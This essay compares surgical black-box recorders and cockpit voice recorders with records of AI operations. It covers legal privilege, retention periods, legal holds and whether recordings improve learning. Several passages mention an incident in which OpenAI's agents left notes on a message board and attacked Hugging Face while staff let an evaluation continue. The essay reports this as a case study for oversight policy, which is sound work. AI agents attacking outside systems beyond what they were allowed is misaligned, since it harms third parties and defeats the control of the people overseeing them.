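Engineers who supervise AI agents can talk privately by phone, in a separate chat or down the corridor, while a surgical team can't leave the patient to do so. The engineers' resistance would therefore be much harder to see than a camera facing the wall. In the example of the deleted order records, an engineer who knew that the company kept recordings of its calls might have used a personal phone to call the colleague, leaving investigators without the recording that explained the decision.

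A company could look for signs that staff are moving discussions to private calls, such as important decisions that appear in a recorded channel with no discussion before them. These signs are ambiguous, because an engineer working alone at night can also decide without discussion. Banning private calls would be hard to enforce and would confirm staff's suspicions about the purpose of the recording.

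Anonymity is also a weaker protection here. A large hospital has enough surgeons and nurses that people from another department may not recognize who is in a clip with blurred faces, but an on-call team might have only two or three members and a published rota. Approval software also has to identify who clicked the button, because only certain people are allowed to. Disguising voices on a call between the only two engineers on duty would not hide who they are, so their protection would have to come from rules about who can hear the recording and what they can do with it. Many French staff doubted these kinds of safeguards.

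In other respects, engineers may accept recording more readily than operating-room staff. They already do much of their work in channels that save what they write, and a stored chat message is less intrusive than a camera on the ceiling. Cruise's employees wrote freely on the night of the San Francisco accident, so keeping messages doesn't silence everyone, at least in an emergency. But nobody had told those employees that they were creating a safety record, and extracts from their messages later appeared in a public filing. Engineers elsewhere who have read it may be more careful about what they write.

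The Ottawa interviews suggest that people judge a recorder partly by who controls it, which would be a problem at OpenAI. Three safety researchers whom the company dismissed, in a case that did not involve a recorder, say their former colleagues are afraid to speak up. If they are even partly right, staff would have little reason to believe management's assurances about recordings of their conversations.

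In an AI company, Ottawa's right to withdraw a recording within 48 hours would tend to destroy the evidence of mistakes that came to light quickly and preserve the rest. The engineer who approved the deletion would learn of the mistake the next morning and still have more than a day to have the recording of the call erased. OpenAI's on-call staff would have lost the right to withdraw long before they had a reason to use it, because the break-in at Hugging Face came about two weeks after they advised letting the June evaluation continue. To avoid this problem, a company would have to ask for consent before a shift and refuse to let anyone withdraw it after an incident. Those are stricter terms than Ottawa's clinicians accepted.

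## Whether recordings can be kept out of court

The fear among French staff that recordings would be used against them raises the question of whether a hospital can refuse to hand one over. In a lawsuit, each side can normally demand relevant documents and recordings from the other, a process called discovery. A privilege is an exception that lets its holder refuse. American hospitals can claim several privileges, but these protect a hospital's later review of an operation much more reliably than the video of it.

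### State peer-review laws

*Odd Man Out?* (Kels, 2013) reports that every American state has some form of privilege for medical peer review, in which doctors assess one another's work. *Machine MD* (Davidson, Nunnelley et al., 2023) describes a workshop on the OR Black Box, where the law professor Nathan Cortez explained how two kinds of state law would treat its recordings. Some states protect only records that a hospital creates for peer review. In those states, a patient could argue that the raw video is a key part of the medical record and therefore open to discovery. Other states also protect records that trigger a review, which makes that argument harder to win.

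Cortez found few rulings on surgical videos. In those rulings, judges seem to look at why the hospital made the video. They have kept out videos made for teaching or quality improvement, but a video made for the patient's record could be open to discovery.

That test is awkward for a recorder that runs through every operation, because staff may find several uses for the same footage. At Stanford, a recording eventually showed that an apparently missing needle had never existed. If the team could have checked it before closing the incisions, doing so would have been part of treating the patient, and a lawyer could have argued that the recording belonged in the patient's record. A hospital that wants to keep its recordings privileged therefore has a reason not to use them for patient care.

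A state privilege may also fail in federal court. It normally still applies in malpractice suits, which are usually decided under state law, but it may not apply in civil rights suits. McGuireWoods' *New York City’s “Peer Review” Privilege and Alligators in the Sewers* describes a 2026 case over a man who died by suicide in the city's custody. The city withheld a report on his death, claiming a peer-review privilege. The federal court held that the city had claimed the privilege too late, and cited many earlier decisions rejecting such a privilege.

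The Health Care Quality Improvement Act of 1986, a federal law, appears to give data collected for peer review little protection from discovery. According to Presnell on Privileges' *Peer Review Privilege in Federal Courts* (2025), the Act gives immunity to people who take part in peer review, and most courts refuse to treat that immunity as a privilege over evidence. Grantcharov, the recorder's inventor, said in Relias Media's *Newly developed surgical ‘black box’ is similar to airplane device* (2015) that the Act does protect such data. In the same article, the lawyer M. Daria Niewenhous warned that the protection was not ironclad and that recordings could become part of the patient's record as their use spread.

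### The 2005 federal privilege

Congress created a stronger protection in the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005. The Act encourages hospitals to report errors and hazards to patient safety organisations, which are outside bodies that collect and analyse such reports. It protects "patient safety work product", which can include records and statements used to improve patient safety, according to LexBlog.

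The Act does not protect a patient's medical record, or other original records that a hospital keeps for its own reasons, even if the hospital sends copies to a patient safety organisation. A hospital could plausibly protect an analyst's report that it commissioned for such an organisation. To protect the video as well, it would probably have to record solely for the organisation and keep the footage apart from its other records.

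Even then, a state court might read the Act narrowly. According to The Hospitalist, Florida's Supreme Court ruled that reports which state law requires hospitals to make are not patient safety work product, so patients can obtain them. The Hospitalist also reports that Pennsylvania's Supreme Court refused to protect documents that a hospital's outside contractor had produced. That decision concerned the state's own peer-review law, but it is relevant to hospitals that pay the recorder's maker to analyse their footage.

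### One operation, several kinds of evidence

A New York malpractice case shows how a court can treat a video separately from the discussion that follows it. In *Cone v El-Hamamsy* (2024), the executor of a patient's estate sued Mount Sinai Hospital and several individuals. She asked for all videos and photographs of the patient, and for statements the defendants had made in the hospital's internal reviews.

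The judge ordered the defendants to hand over complete copies of the videos and photographs. New York law requires full disclosure of recordings that involve a party to a lawsuit, provided they are relevant and not privileged. The judge did not say whether the videos came from an operating-room recorder or discuss whether anyone had made them for a quality review. A hospital that could prove it had recorded solely for that purpose might have had a stronger case for withholding them.

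The judge treated the internal reviews differently. New York protects a hospital's quality review records, but the hospital has to prove that each document qualifies. The courts have suggested that this takes specific evidence, such as a sworn statement that the review committee requested the document and used it. The defendants argued that some emails mixed protected and unprotected material, so the judge told them to submit the disputed documents for private inspection.

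In a 2026 ruling, another New York state court judge added that the privilege does not cover what a witness personally knows about a patient's care. Together, the two decisions suggest the following treatment.

| Evidence | Likely treatment in New York |
|---|---|
| Video of the patient | Open to discovery unless the hospital proves a privilege |
| Analysis requested and used by the review committee | Protected |
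| What a surgeon who is now being sued said at the review | Open to discovery |
| What a nurse who is not being sued said at the review | Protected |
| What either of them remembers of the operation | Open to questioning |
| Review material the hospital deliberately gave to the patient's side | No longer protected |

The exception for people who are being sued is a serious problem for debriefings. If a surgeon admits at a review to having misread the anatomy, the patient's lawyer may later obtain that admission. Nobody at the meeting knows who will be sued, so everyone has a reason to be careful about what they say. The exception has a sensible purpose, since without it a defendant could give one account to colleagues and another to the court.

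It is still unclear how courts will treat the recorders themselves. As of March 2023, no one had requested or used OR Black Box data in a court case, according to Taylor's summary of a Wall Street Journal report. Lawyers quoted by Relias Media say data from robotic surgery has already been used in malpractice cases, and one saw no reason a black box would be different.

### European law

European privacy law focuses on the purpose of a recording. *Legal perspectives on black box recording devices in the operating environment* (van Dalen, Legemaate and colleagues, 2019) reviews 20 papers and explains that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires hospitals to collect personal data for specific, stated purposes and keep it no longer than necessary. The review concludes that hospitals do not have to add data to a patient's medical record if they collected it solely to improve the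 quality of care.

That helps a hospital argue that the video is not part of the medical record, but it does not make the video privileged. A court may still want evidence from outside the record. The review says courts do not need the video "if patient medical records are well maintained", but often they are not. In the Toronto needle study, the charts left out most of the injuries, so they would have been of little use to most of the injured patients. Van Dalen and colleagues themselves call for clearer legislation on who is responsible for the data.

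### Whether recordings help clinicians in court

Clinicians might worry less about recordings being used in court if the recordings usually supported them. Constable and colleagues claim that they do, but cite only a 2019 review by van Dalen and colleagues, whose abstract doesn't report that finding or say how many cases clinicians won or lost.

Grantcharov had made similar claims in 2015. In an article published by AORN (2015), an American association of operating-room nurses, he wrote that the recorder would help surgical teams in court "in the vast majority of cases". He told Relias Media much the same. He gave no figures in either place, and his recorder had been in use for less than two years, so these were predictions by someone with an interest in hospitals adopting it. That July he had also told CMAJ (2015), the Canadian Medical Association's journal, that the data should be kept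 out of court. The two views are compatible, because staff may fear evidence that would help them, but keeping the data out of court is harder to justify if it would usually help them.

A trauma surgeon writing in Physician's Weekly describes an intoxicated patient who accused the team of assault after they restrained him. The hospital had filmed his treatment for quality improvement, and a nurse told the police that the video was privileged. The police got a court order for it in less than an hour. The video confirmed the team's account, but the surgeon was alarmed at how quickly the protection had failed. This was a criminal investigation, so it is weak evidence of how a judge would treat the same video in a malpractice suit.

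Sorry Works!, a campaign for doctors to be open about their mistakes, quotes a lawyer who found surgical videos useful whatever they showed. If a video showed that the client was at fault, the lawyer settled quickly. If other lawyers do the same, the cases that reach trial will tend to be those where the video favours the clinician. Even an accurate count of courtroom victories would then overstate how often recordings help clinicians.

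Recordings seem to help clinicians who did nothing wrong and hurt some of those who did, but nobody has established how many fall into each group. The Toronto study suggests that those hurt include surgeons who would otherwise have had little to fear, because nothing in the chart would have revealed the injury.

### The arguments for and against protection

The best argument for protection is that surgical teams will talk less if they expect a lawyer to watch the footage, and that this will harm patients. Ellen Epstein Cohen, who defends doctors in malpractice cases, made this argument at a 2009 conference, in a talk published by CRICO, an insurer of Harvard's hospitals. Lawyers like her want surgical teams to talk throughout an operation, and she feared that cameras would produce "a very quiet OR". The same reasoning applies to reviews. If surgeons won't admit mistakes to colleagues, the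 hospital can't learn from them, and injured patients gain no evidence either, because there is no admission to use.

Another worry is that jurors will misunderstand what they see. The trauma surgeon notes that emergency treatment can look brutal even when the team does everything right. Jurors would also watch with hindsight, a problem *Surgery is Thinking* (2026) raises about surgical video. These problems are a reason for expert testimony and careful jury instructions, but a weak reason to withhold the video altogether, since jurors judge written records with the same hindsight.

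Patients have a strong argument against making recordings privileged. A patient under anaesthetic cannot testify about the operation, and everyone who can is either a possible defendant or a defendant's colleague. If the video is privileged, the hospital may know exactly how the patient was injured while the patient cannot prove that anyone was at fault. A hospital that can waive its privilege could also release the recordings that clear its staff and withhold the rest.

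Secrecy can harm future patients too. Law Bulletin Media's *Fatal Flaws* (2019) discusses secret recordings, obtained by The New York Times, of doctors' meetings at the University of North Carolina Children's Hospital in 2016 and 2017. Children with complex heart conditions were dying at higher rates than expected, and even low-risk operations were causing too many complications. Doctors discussed the crisis in meetings of the kind that peer-review laws protect, and parents had no access to those discussions. A law firm that represents injured patients distributes the article, so it is not a neutral source, but the case shows that families may not hear about a danger in time even when doctors discuss it candidly among themselves.

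Both sides rely on assumptions about behaviour that few people have tested. New York's courts say that confidentiality makes reviews more candid, but they treat this as the legislature's purpose and have not measured it. Kels points out that the protection loses value if doctors cannot predict whether a court will see what they say, and American law makes this hard to predict.

New York treats the video and the later review differently, which is a reasonable compromise for surgery, where the patient mostly needs to know what happened to their body. This works less well for a deliberation record, because the conversation often contains the facts. When an engineer says that the accounts department surely keeps its own backup, the remark is both a candid comment to colleagues and the decisive fact about the accident, so a court cannot disclose the fact while protecting the conversation. Aviation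 law has had to address this problem directly, because a cockpit voice recording consists largely of such remarks.

### The Halifax cockpit recording

On 29 March 2015, an Air Canada flight approaching Halifax cut through power lines and hit the ground short of the runway, according to WeirFoulds' *Transportation Notes*. Everyone survived, but some people were injured. Passengers brought a class action blaming the airline, its pilots, the airport, the aircraft's manufacturer Airbus, and others. Canada's Transportation Safety Board, an independent federal agency, had taken the cockpit voice recorder and published a report on the accident.

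Airbus asked the court for the audio and transcript, arguing that it needed them to show what had caused the crash, according to Canadian Lawyer's *In ruling on disclosure of airplane cockpit voice recordings*. The Board objected. Under Canadian law, nobody has to produce a cockpit recording in legal proceedings unless a court or coroner orders it. Before ordering its production, the judge must examine the recording in private, hear from the Board, and then decide whether the public interest in the proper administration of justice outweighs the recording's privilege.

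The Nova Scotia judge listened to the recording and ordered its release. On appeal, the Supreme Court of Canada explained the test in *Canada (Transportation Safety Board) v. Carroll-Byrne* (2022). A recording stays closed by default, and whoever wants it released must show that it may contain evidence that is relevant, helps to prove something and is not available elsewhere. The judge weighs this against the public's interest in transportation safety. The court warned judges not to release recordings routinely just because audio is reliable evidence, and said that a class action should carry no special weight.

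Seven of the nine judges upheld the order. The law leaves weighing the evidence to the judge who heard the recording, so they would have intervened only if he had made a legal error, made a clear and serious factual error, or abused his discretion.

The other two, Justices Côté and Brown, would have allowed the Board's appeal. According to the Supreme Court of Canada's summary of the case, Côté found legal errors in the original ruling and thought the Board should have been able to discuss the recording without the public or the other parties present, as it had wanted. It is hard to explain why a passage is unimportant without revealing what it contains. The majority replied that the Board could make its case without revealing the contents, and that a judge who needed more help could invite private arguments after notifying the other parties.

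The judge released the recording to the parties on conditions and did not make it public. *Privilege and the search for truth* (Grossman, Pasalic and colleagues, 2022) describes the dispute as concerning only the recording's relevant portions.

The 1990 American law on cockpit recordings gives litigants more at the outset, because the NTSB publishes the parts of the transcript it considers relevant to the accident. A judge can release the audio only if the published transcript does not provide enough information for a fair trial, and must then restrict use of the audio to that case. In Halifax, by contrast, Airbus needed a court order even for the transcript.

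In the Halifax case, the judge found the recording necessary even though the pilots were alive and could testify, so a company should not assume that recordings of its engineers will stay confidential just because the engineers are available as witnesses. The aircraft's manufacturer had requested the recording. An AI company sued over an accident could likewise demand its customer's deliberation record, hoping to show that the operators had ignored a warning.

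### Investigations led by lawyers

A company whose recordings aren't protected by a special statute can ask its lawyers to run the investigation. American law protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer about legal advice. The work-product doctrine also protects documents that a party prepares because of a lawsuit it faces or expects. Neither protection covers a document just because a lawyer's name is on it, as the bank Capital One learned in 2020.

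A hacker had stolen data on about 100 million Americans from Capital One the year before. The bank already had a contract with Mandiant, a cybersecurity company, to help with such incidents. After the breach, the bank's outside law firm signed another agreement that had Mandiant do the same kind of work at the lawyers' direction and report to them. Customers sued and asked for Mandiant's report.

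In *In re Capital One Consumer Data Security Breach Litigation*, a federal magistrate judge in Virginia ordered the bank to hand over Mandiant's report on the breach, and a district judge upheld the order a month later. They did so because they concluded that the bank would have commissioned a substantially similar report even if it had not expected to be sued. The bank had first paid Mandiant out of money set aside under their existing contract, which it classed as a business expense. It had also given the report to about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountants.

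The bank had circulated its report widely enough for people to use it, and the judges took that as evidence that it served more than a legal purpose. A company that wants to protect its next report can commission a separate investigation for its lawyers, pay for it from the legal budget and show it to very few people. But the engineers who could fix the problem might then never read the findings.

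An investigation by lawyers does not make the underlying evidence privileged. Cruise's employees wrote their messages on the night of the accident to manage a crisis, and the messages did not become legal advice when Quinn Emanuel collected them. Cruise could have tried to withhold the firm's analysis, but chose to make it public.

### What an AI developer could withhold

Hospital peer-review laws and the 2005 Act cover health care, so they don't protect a company that runs software agents. Lawyers sometimes claim a broader privilege for an organisation's honest criticism of itself. McGuireWoods says such privileges exist only in very narrow areas, mostly medical ones, so an AI developer would be unwise to promise its staff that a court would recognise one.

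Some AI laws restrict what officials may reveal. The EU's AI Act requires authorities to respect the confidentiality of information they obtain while enforcing it, and California's 2025 law on advanced AI exempts companies' incident reports from public-records requests. Neither provision stops an injured party from demanding the company's own copies in a lawsuit.

Agent logs are probably the hardest material to withhold. Software creates them automatically during ordinary work, whether or not anyone expects a lawsuit, and no lawyer is involved. A developer could ask a judge to limit who sees them if they reveal, for instance, trade secrets or security weaknesses. Such a limit would keep them from the public, but usually not from the other side's lawyers and experts.

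Most staff discussions are in the same position. If OpenAI's on-call staff debated on 27 June whether to stop the evaluation, they were making an operational decision, and adding a lawyer to the chat would not have turned their discussion into legal advice. The same applies to the longer private version of the METR and Redwood report. The investigators wrote it to explain the agents' behaviour, so OpenAI would struggle to argue that it existed only because of a lawsuit.

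This problem is now real for OpenAI, which California sued in November 2026. Anyone trying to hold the company responsible for the attack on Hugging Face would want to show that its staff could have foreseen the danger. They would naturally look at the reasons behind the June advice and the July restart.

A company that keeps a paired record of all its AI operations makes the Capital One problem worse for itself. It would create the record every day for safety, regardless of any lawsuit, so it could hardly claim that a lawsuit was the reason for making it. A hospital, by contrast, gets protection for its records by having an established programme of quality review. AI developers that do the equivalent get no comparable protection, and their lawyers may well advise them to write less down.

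Legislators could change that by extending either model. A law based on New York's would protect later debriefings but leave the logs and the original conversations available to courts. That would encourage honest reviews without hiding what happened, although engineers would still have to be careful about what they said during the incident. A law based on Canada's would also keep recorded conversations out of court unless a judge found them necessary, which would do more to reassure staff.

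But the Canadian privilege comes with an independent agency that takes the recording, investigates the accident and tells the public what caused it. Passengers would have had the Board's findings even if Airbus had lost. AI developers hold their own records, and OpenAI's agreement with its outside investigators kept them from assessing the company's response. If Congress gave AI developers the same privilege without an independent investigator, the public might never learn why the staff let the evaluation continue.

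## How long to keep recordings and logs

Once a recording is deleted, a court can't order a company to hand it over, and investigators can't listen to it. Hospitals, airlines and AI developers all delete or overwrite recordings and logs on schedules that differ widely.

| Record | How long it lasts | Main reason for the period |
|---|---|---|
| Cockpit sound, old US rule | Last 2 hours | Early recorders held little |
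| Cockpit sound, new US rule | Last 25 hours | Airlines often recognise an incident late |
| Operating-room recordings at Stanford | 30 days | Privacy of staff and patients |
| Anthropic's customer data, 2025 | 30 days, or up to two years after a detected breach of its rules | Privacy, weighed against the need to investigate misuse |
| Customer data under zero-retention contracts | Not stored unless the law requires it | Customers' confidentiality |
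| Logs of high-risk AI systems in the EU | At least six months, starting in December 2027 | Being able to trace what a system did |

Stanford's one-month limit is a privacy measure, which Bai (2022) mentions alongside blurred faces and distorted voices in *'Black boxes' in Stanford Hospital operating rooms aid training and safety*. A month would also have been long enough for most of the Amsterdam debriefings. Stanford seems to keep some of the figures it extracts for longer than the recordings, since Bai says the data could show how often staff had used each instrument over the previous 12 months. These counts help a manager decide which instruments to put on the tray, but they can't answer questions about anything that wasn't measured before the recordings were deleted.

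The figures for AI developers come from Ezell and colleagues, who recommend a similar arrangement for agents. Developers would keep complete logs for a default period and extend it for an investigation or for riskier work, such as spending a user's money. The 2025 periods cover only customers' use, and they may have changed because companies often revise their terms. OpenAI evidently keeps some logs of its own training runs for longer, because in late August 2026 it could still trace the Hugging Face attack to a note that an agent had left on 12 May.

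The EU's AI Act will require organisations that use a high-risk AI system, a legal category that includes software for screening job applicants, to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. According to ComplexDiscovery's *When the agent becomes a witness*, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed this duty to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The duty does not require anyone to keep staff conversations.

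### The overwritten Alaska Airlines recording

On 5 January 2024, an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737-9 lost a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, while climbing out of Portland, Oregon. The crew landed safely, and eight people had minor injuries. The flight data recorder held about 68 hours of readings, including the whole flight, but the voice recorder held no audio from the flight.

NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025) explains how the cockpit audio of the blowout was overwritten. The voice recorder kept only the last two hours of sound and ran for as long as the aircraft had power. The door plug blew out at 5:12 p.m., so someone had to switch the recorder off by about 7:12 to keep the audio of that moment. The aircraft had landed by about 5:30, which left more than an hour and a half. The airline's manual told pilots to pull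 the recorder's circuit breaker as soon as possible after securing the aircraft, but they did not, and maintenance staff arrived too late. The surviving audio begins at 6:31 p.m., so the recorder was still running at 8:31.

Despite the loss, the NTSB found the cause, which was that Boeing's workers had failed to put back four bolts at the factory. But without the recording, investigators could not determine whether anything besides the noise had kept the captain and a flight attendant from speaking over the interphone, which they had tried repeatedly to do. Everyone involved had survived and could describe the flight, but their accounts did not settle the question.

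The NTSB lists 22 investigations since October 2018 that were hampered because a cockpit voice recorder had overwritten the relevant audio. Ten of them concerned runway incursions, in which an aircraft, vehicle or person is on a runway when it should not be. A major crash usually cuts the recorder's power, which preserves the recording, but after a near miss the aircraft often flies on and the recorder keeps recording over older audio. In July 2017, an Air Canada jet approaching San Francisco lined up with a taxiway instead of the runway, descended to 100 feet and passed over two aircraft. According to the FAA's *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026), the recording was overwritten before airline officials learned how serious the event was.

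### The 25-hour rule and the pilots' objections

The first mandatory voice recorders held 30 minutes, and the requirement later rose to two hours. The FAA's rule of 2 February 2026 raises it to 25 hours for new aircraft. According to the agency's August 2026 notice, *Requirements for Aircraft to be Equipped with 25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorders (CVR)*, airliners built since 16 May 2025 must already comply. The rule will extend to heavier aircraft with fewer than 30 seats if they are built from February 2027, and to lighter ones built from February 2029. A 2024 law gives airliners already in service, including the one in the Alaska Airlines accident, until 16 May 2030 to comply. Europe has required 25 hours on large new aircraft since 2021.

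The equipment is fairly cheap. The FAA estimates that a 25-hour recorder adds at most about $5,209 to the cost of a new aircraft. Replacing the recorders in existing aircraft would cost about $25,000 each, or $582 million for the 23,273 aircraft it counted. The NTSB counted only 13,500 aircraft, which would bring the total to about $338 million at the same price.

Privacy was the more difficult objection. Thirty-seven commenters on the proposal raised it, including several pilots' unions. They feared that airlines would use recordings to discipline pilots and that crews would censor themselves. Three commenters pointed out that a 25-hour recording would also include earlier flights unrelated to the incident.

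The Air Line Pilots Association, the largest pilots' union in the United States, wanted severe restrictions on access to the recordings but did not reject the proposal outright, according to the aviation website Mentour Pilot. Flying's *FAA Proposes Extending Cockpit Voice Recording to 25 Hours* quotes the union's president as saying that the law requires the NTSB to protect the recordings but does not stop airlines or others from disclosing them.

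The FAA replied that the existing limits on its own use of recordings would still apply, and that nobody had reported it misusing one. But it said that it has no authority over what an airline does with a recording it holds, and that pilots should raise such concerns with the airline. This left the union's main complaint unanswered. An AI company that records its own staff is in the airline's position, so a longer retention period would probably meet the same objection unless the company also limited its managers' access.

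IFALPA, the international pilots' federation, wants crews to keep a control that erases the recording. It cites cases where recordings reached the media and where airline staff listened to crews for internal purposes. The control would protect pilots after an ordinary flight, but it would also let them erase the recording of a near miss before anyone else knew about the incident.

### Thirty days and the Hugging Face incident

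Even a 30-day retention period would have been too short for the incident at OpenAI. The first note appeared on the agents' message board on 12 May, 69 days before OpenAI learned on 20 July that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The on-call staff gave their advice on 27 June, 33 days before the outside investigators' first visit on 30 July. The table shows what would have happened if OpenAI had deleted each record after 30 days.

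| Record | Created | Deleted | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| First note on the message board | 12 May | 11 June | Gone 39 days before OpenAI identified the attack |
| A team's discussion of the board | About 26 May | About 25 June | Gone about two days before the June alert |
| On-call staff's discussion of the June alert | 27 June | 27 July | Gone three days before the outside investigators arrived |
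| Discussion of the restart | 7 July | 6 August | Gone ten days before the investigators finished |

Losing the May discussion could have done harm well before any investigation. If the responders on 27 June had searched the company's messages for earlier reports of the board, they would have found nothing.

In practice, a company would stop deleting records once it knew it had a serious incident. If OpenAI had stopped on 20 July, it would have kept everything since 20 June, including the discussions of the alert and the restart, but lost the discussions from May. A 90-day period would have kept those as well. One incident is a weak basis for choosing a retention period, but it suggests that a period borrowed from surgery is too short for AI operations. A surgical team often knows by the end of an operation that something went wrong, while OpenAI's agents misbehaved for two months before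 the company understood what they had done.

### How much storage it takes

The operating-room recorder captures about 10 to 15 gigabytes per room per hour, day and night, Grantcharov said on Stanford University's podcast *AI Frontiers*. Keeping 30 days (720 hours) of recordings would therefore take 7.2 to 10.8 terabytes per room, or roughly 100 to 150 terabytes for Stanford's 14 rooms. Keeping them for 90 days would triple that.

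Most of this is presumably video, which an AI operations team would rarely need. Telephone sound at the standard rate of 64 kilobits per second takes up about 29 megabytes an hour. A line left open for 30 days would produce about 21 gigabytes, as much as an operating room produces in about two hours. Text takes up even less space. A million tokens take up roughly four megabytes, so the approximately 1,300 transcripts from the Hugging Face investigation would probably fit on a laptop.

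Storage is a poor reason to delete recordings of a single on-call team's conversations after a month, though a developer that logs every agent for every customer has far more to store. Better reasons are privacy and, from the company's point of view, the risk of lawsuits.

### Legal holds

A legal hold suspends routine deletion. In the United States, a company that expects a lawsuit must keep material likely to be relevant, and a judge can penalise it for failing to do so. A judge can also order a company to keep specific records.

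In 2025, the court hearing copyright cases brought by news publishers and authors against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations that users had deleted themselves. The order was broad and covered future logs. Later that year it was replaced by what ComplexDiscovery calls "a narrower, negotiated arrangement".

Users who deleted a conversation during those months could reasonably have expected it to disappear, but a lawsuit between other parties kept it in storage. Staff whose employer records them would face the same risk. A hospital can tell surgeons that it deletes recordings after 30 days, but it should add that a lawsuit could require it to keep some recordings for years.

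A hold is also a poor substitute for a sensible retention period, because it cannot recover what a company has already deleted. Even if the EU's six-month minimum had applied in the Hugging Face case, it would have covered the note of 12 May only until 12 November, the month California sued OpenAI. By then OpenAI had presumably expected a lawsuit for some time, so a hold should have protected whatever still existed.

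The prospect of lawsuits may influence the retention schedule. A model essay in ComplexDiscovery argues that an organisation that shortens its retention period is choosing, among other things, to have fewer records to produce. The accompanying critique accepts that such choices shape the evidence but rejects the claim that the motive is defensive. The objection seems fair, because a company could adopt a 30-day rule either to protect its staff's privacy or to hide their mistakes.

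### Preserving records after an alert

A common compromise is to delete records quickly by default and preserve them when something goes wrong. Pilots preserve a recording by pulling the recorder's circuit breaker, and Stanford's staff do so by requesting it within 30 days. This approach limits how much ordinary conversation an organisation keeps, but it depends on someone recognising the incident in time.

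Alaska Airlines knew an accident had occurred, because the aircraft had landed with a hole in its side, but it still did not preserve the recording. The NTSB had called for better preservation procedures in 2002, and in 2003 the FAA advised airlines to adopt them. After the accident, the NTSB asked the FAA to require such procedures for ground staff as well as crews.

The FAA responded in July 2026 with a voluntary safety alert, *Data Preservation for Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR)*. It recommends that airlines make sure their manuals tell staff to pull the circuit breaker, as Alaska Airlines' manual already did. More usefully, it suggests putting the instruction in the manuals for dispatchers and maintenance staff too. Alaska Airlines gave its ground staff this responsibility after the accident, and the NTSB believes doing so earlier would probably have saved the recording.

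AI incidents can be much harder to recognise. People who have just decided that an evaluation need not stop, as OpenAI's on-call staff did in June, have little reason to preserve the discussion that led to their decision. They would also be deciding whether to keep evidence about their own judgment. A company could avoid both problems by having a serious alert start the hold automatically. If the June alert had started a hold under a 30-day rule, OpenAI would have kept everything since 28 May, but the hold would still have narrowly missed the other team's observation.

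The company would then have to decide which alerts are serious enough to trigger a hold. If the threshold is too high, the hold will miss incidents that look minor at first, but if it is too low, a busy team will rarely delete anything and staff will stop believing in the 30-day limit. One option is to let each automatic hold expire after another 90 days unless someone outside the team renews it. A hold alone should not allow anyone to listen to the recordings, since most of the conversations it preserves will be unrelated to the alert.

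### Whether the two halves should expire together

In aviation, the recording of the crew's voices has usually been lost before the flight data. The data recorder on the Alaska Airlines aircraft was designed to hold at least 25 hours of readings, but its voice recorder was designed to hold only two hours of sound. The new rule makes the two recording times roughly equal.

There are good reasons to delete conversations sooner than logs. People generally mind a recording of their voice more than a log of what a machine did, and engineers may need months of logs to find a fault that appears only occasionally. Some organisations will also have to keep logs for six months to meet the EU's minimum, and keeping every staff conversation that long would be a considerable intrusion.

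If an organisation deletes recordings before logs, the remaining logs may mislead investigators. Suppose the online shop in the earlier example deletes calls after 30 days to protect staff but keeps logs for six months, and the accounts department does not notice the missing order records until the third month. The logs would make the engineer look careless, and the call that showed otherwise would be gone.

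The logs can also disappear before the recordings do, especially when another company runs the AI system. ComplexDiscovery points out that one agent's records may fall under two retention schedules, the customer's and the provider's. If the provider deletes its logs after 30 days, the customer may have a recording of two engineers discussing a screen but no way to reconstruct what the screen showed.

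Different default periods are therefore reasonable, as long as an alert triggers preservation of both the human records and the AI system's logs for the same span of time. Security staff already tend to save the system's logs, as OpenAI's responders did on 5 July. The procedure would have to require them to save their own messages and calls as well. If a provider holds some of the logs, its contract should require it to preserve them on request. Under a zero-retention contract, the provider would have nothing to preserve, so the customer would need to keep its own copy from the start.

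## Whether recordings improve learning

An organisation that records people only to investigate rare accidents will never use most of what it keeps. The case for routine recording therefore depends on whether anyone learns from the recordings. Supporters of operating-room recorders tend to merge four claims: that recordings reveal more errors, that staff find them useful, that teams then behave differently, and that patients do better. There is good evidence that recordings reveal more errors and some evidence that reviewing them changes behaviour, but very little that patients benefit.

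The broadest summary of the research is a 2025 systematic review by Siegel and colleagues, which covers 17 studies published between 2018 and 2024. All 17 used the OR Black Box, and its inventor co-authored 13 of them. Most of the studies only observed operations. The reviewers rated ten studies as having a low overall risk of bias, but six of those ten had a serious weakness in one of the five areas checked. Most studies were small and short, so the reviewers could not rule out the Hawthorne effect. Some researchers also chose routine operations to show what the recorder could do.

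All 17 studies used the recorder as a measuring tool. The review describes no study that compared patients in recorded operating rooms with similar patients in unrecorded ones, so this research can't show whether installing a recorder makes surgery safer.

### Finding more errors

The figure of 20 errors per operation comes from a Toronto study, *First-year Analysis of the Operating Room Black Box Study* (Jung, Jüni and colleagues, 2020). Analysts reviewed recordings of 132 consecutive patients and counted 3,435 errors, according to Peregrin. That is an average of 26 per operation, higher than the median of 20 because some operations had far more errors than most. The analysts also found a median of eight "events" per operation, which they counted separately from errors. In 84 operations, they noted at least one distraction they classed as cognitive.

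These counts describe a single year. Jung and colleagues aimed to describe what happened in the operating room, and their abstract doesn't compare early operations with later ones or with operations before the recorder was introduced. The study therefore provides no evidence that recording reduced errors.

The best evidence that recordings reveal more than other methods comes from direct comparisons with paperwork, such as the Toronto needle study and the Copenhagen checklist study. For distractions, the advantage is less clear. Siegel and colleagues combined five studies and found an average of 0.98 distractions a minute, while researchers watching operations in person had reported between 0.29 and 1.2, so on that measure recorders did about as well as a person in the room. Recorders can cover many more operations, though. *Remote Assessment of Real-World Surgical Safety Checklist Performance*,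 by Riley, Etheridge and colleagues, covered more than 7,000 operations, using recorders at seven North American medical centres.

The reviewers also combined error rates from three studies and got an average of 0.15 errors a minute, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.01 to 0.31. This average is not reliable, because the studies used different definitions and had very different results. The interval even includes negative error rates, which are impossible.

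### Staff opinions and what staff learned

In nearly all of the Amsterdam questionnaires, respondents recommended the recorder debriefings, but opinions are less favourable among staff who haven't used a recorder. Among the Ontario nurses surveyed by Nippak and colleagues, few of whom had worked with one, 54% expected a recorder to improve the surgical team's awareness of what was going on, and 48% expected better teamwork.

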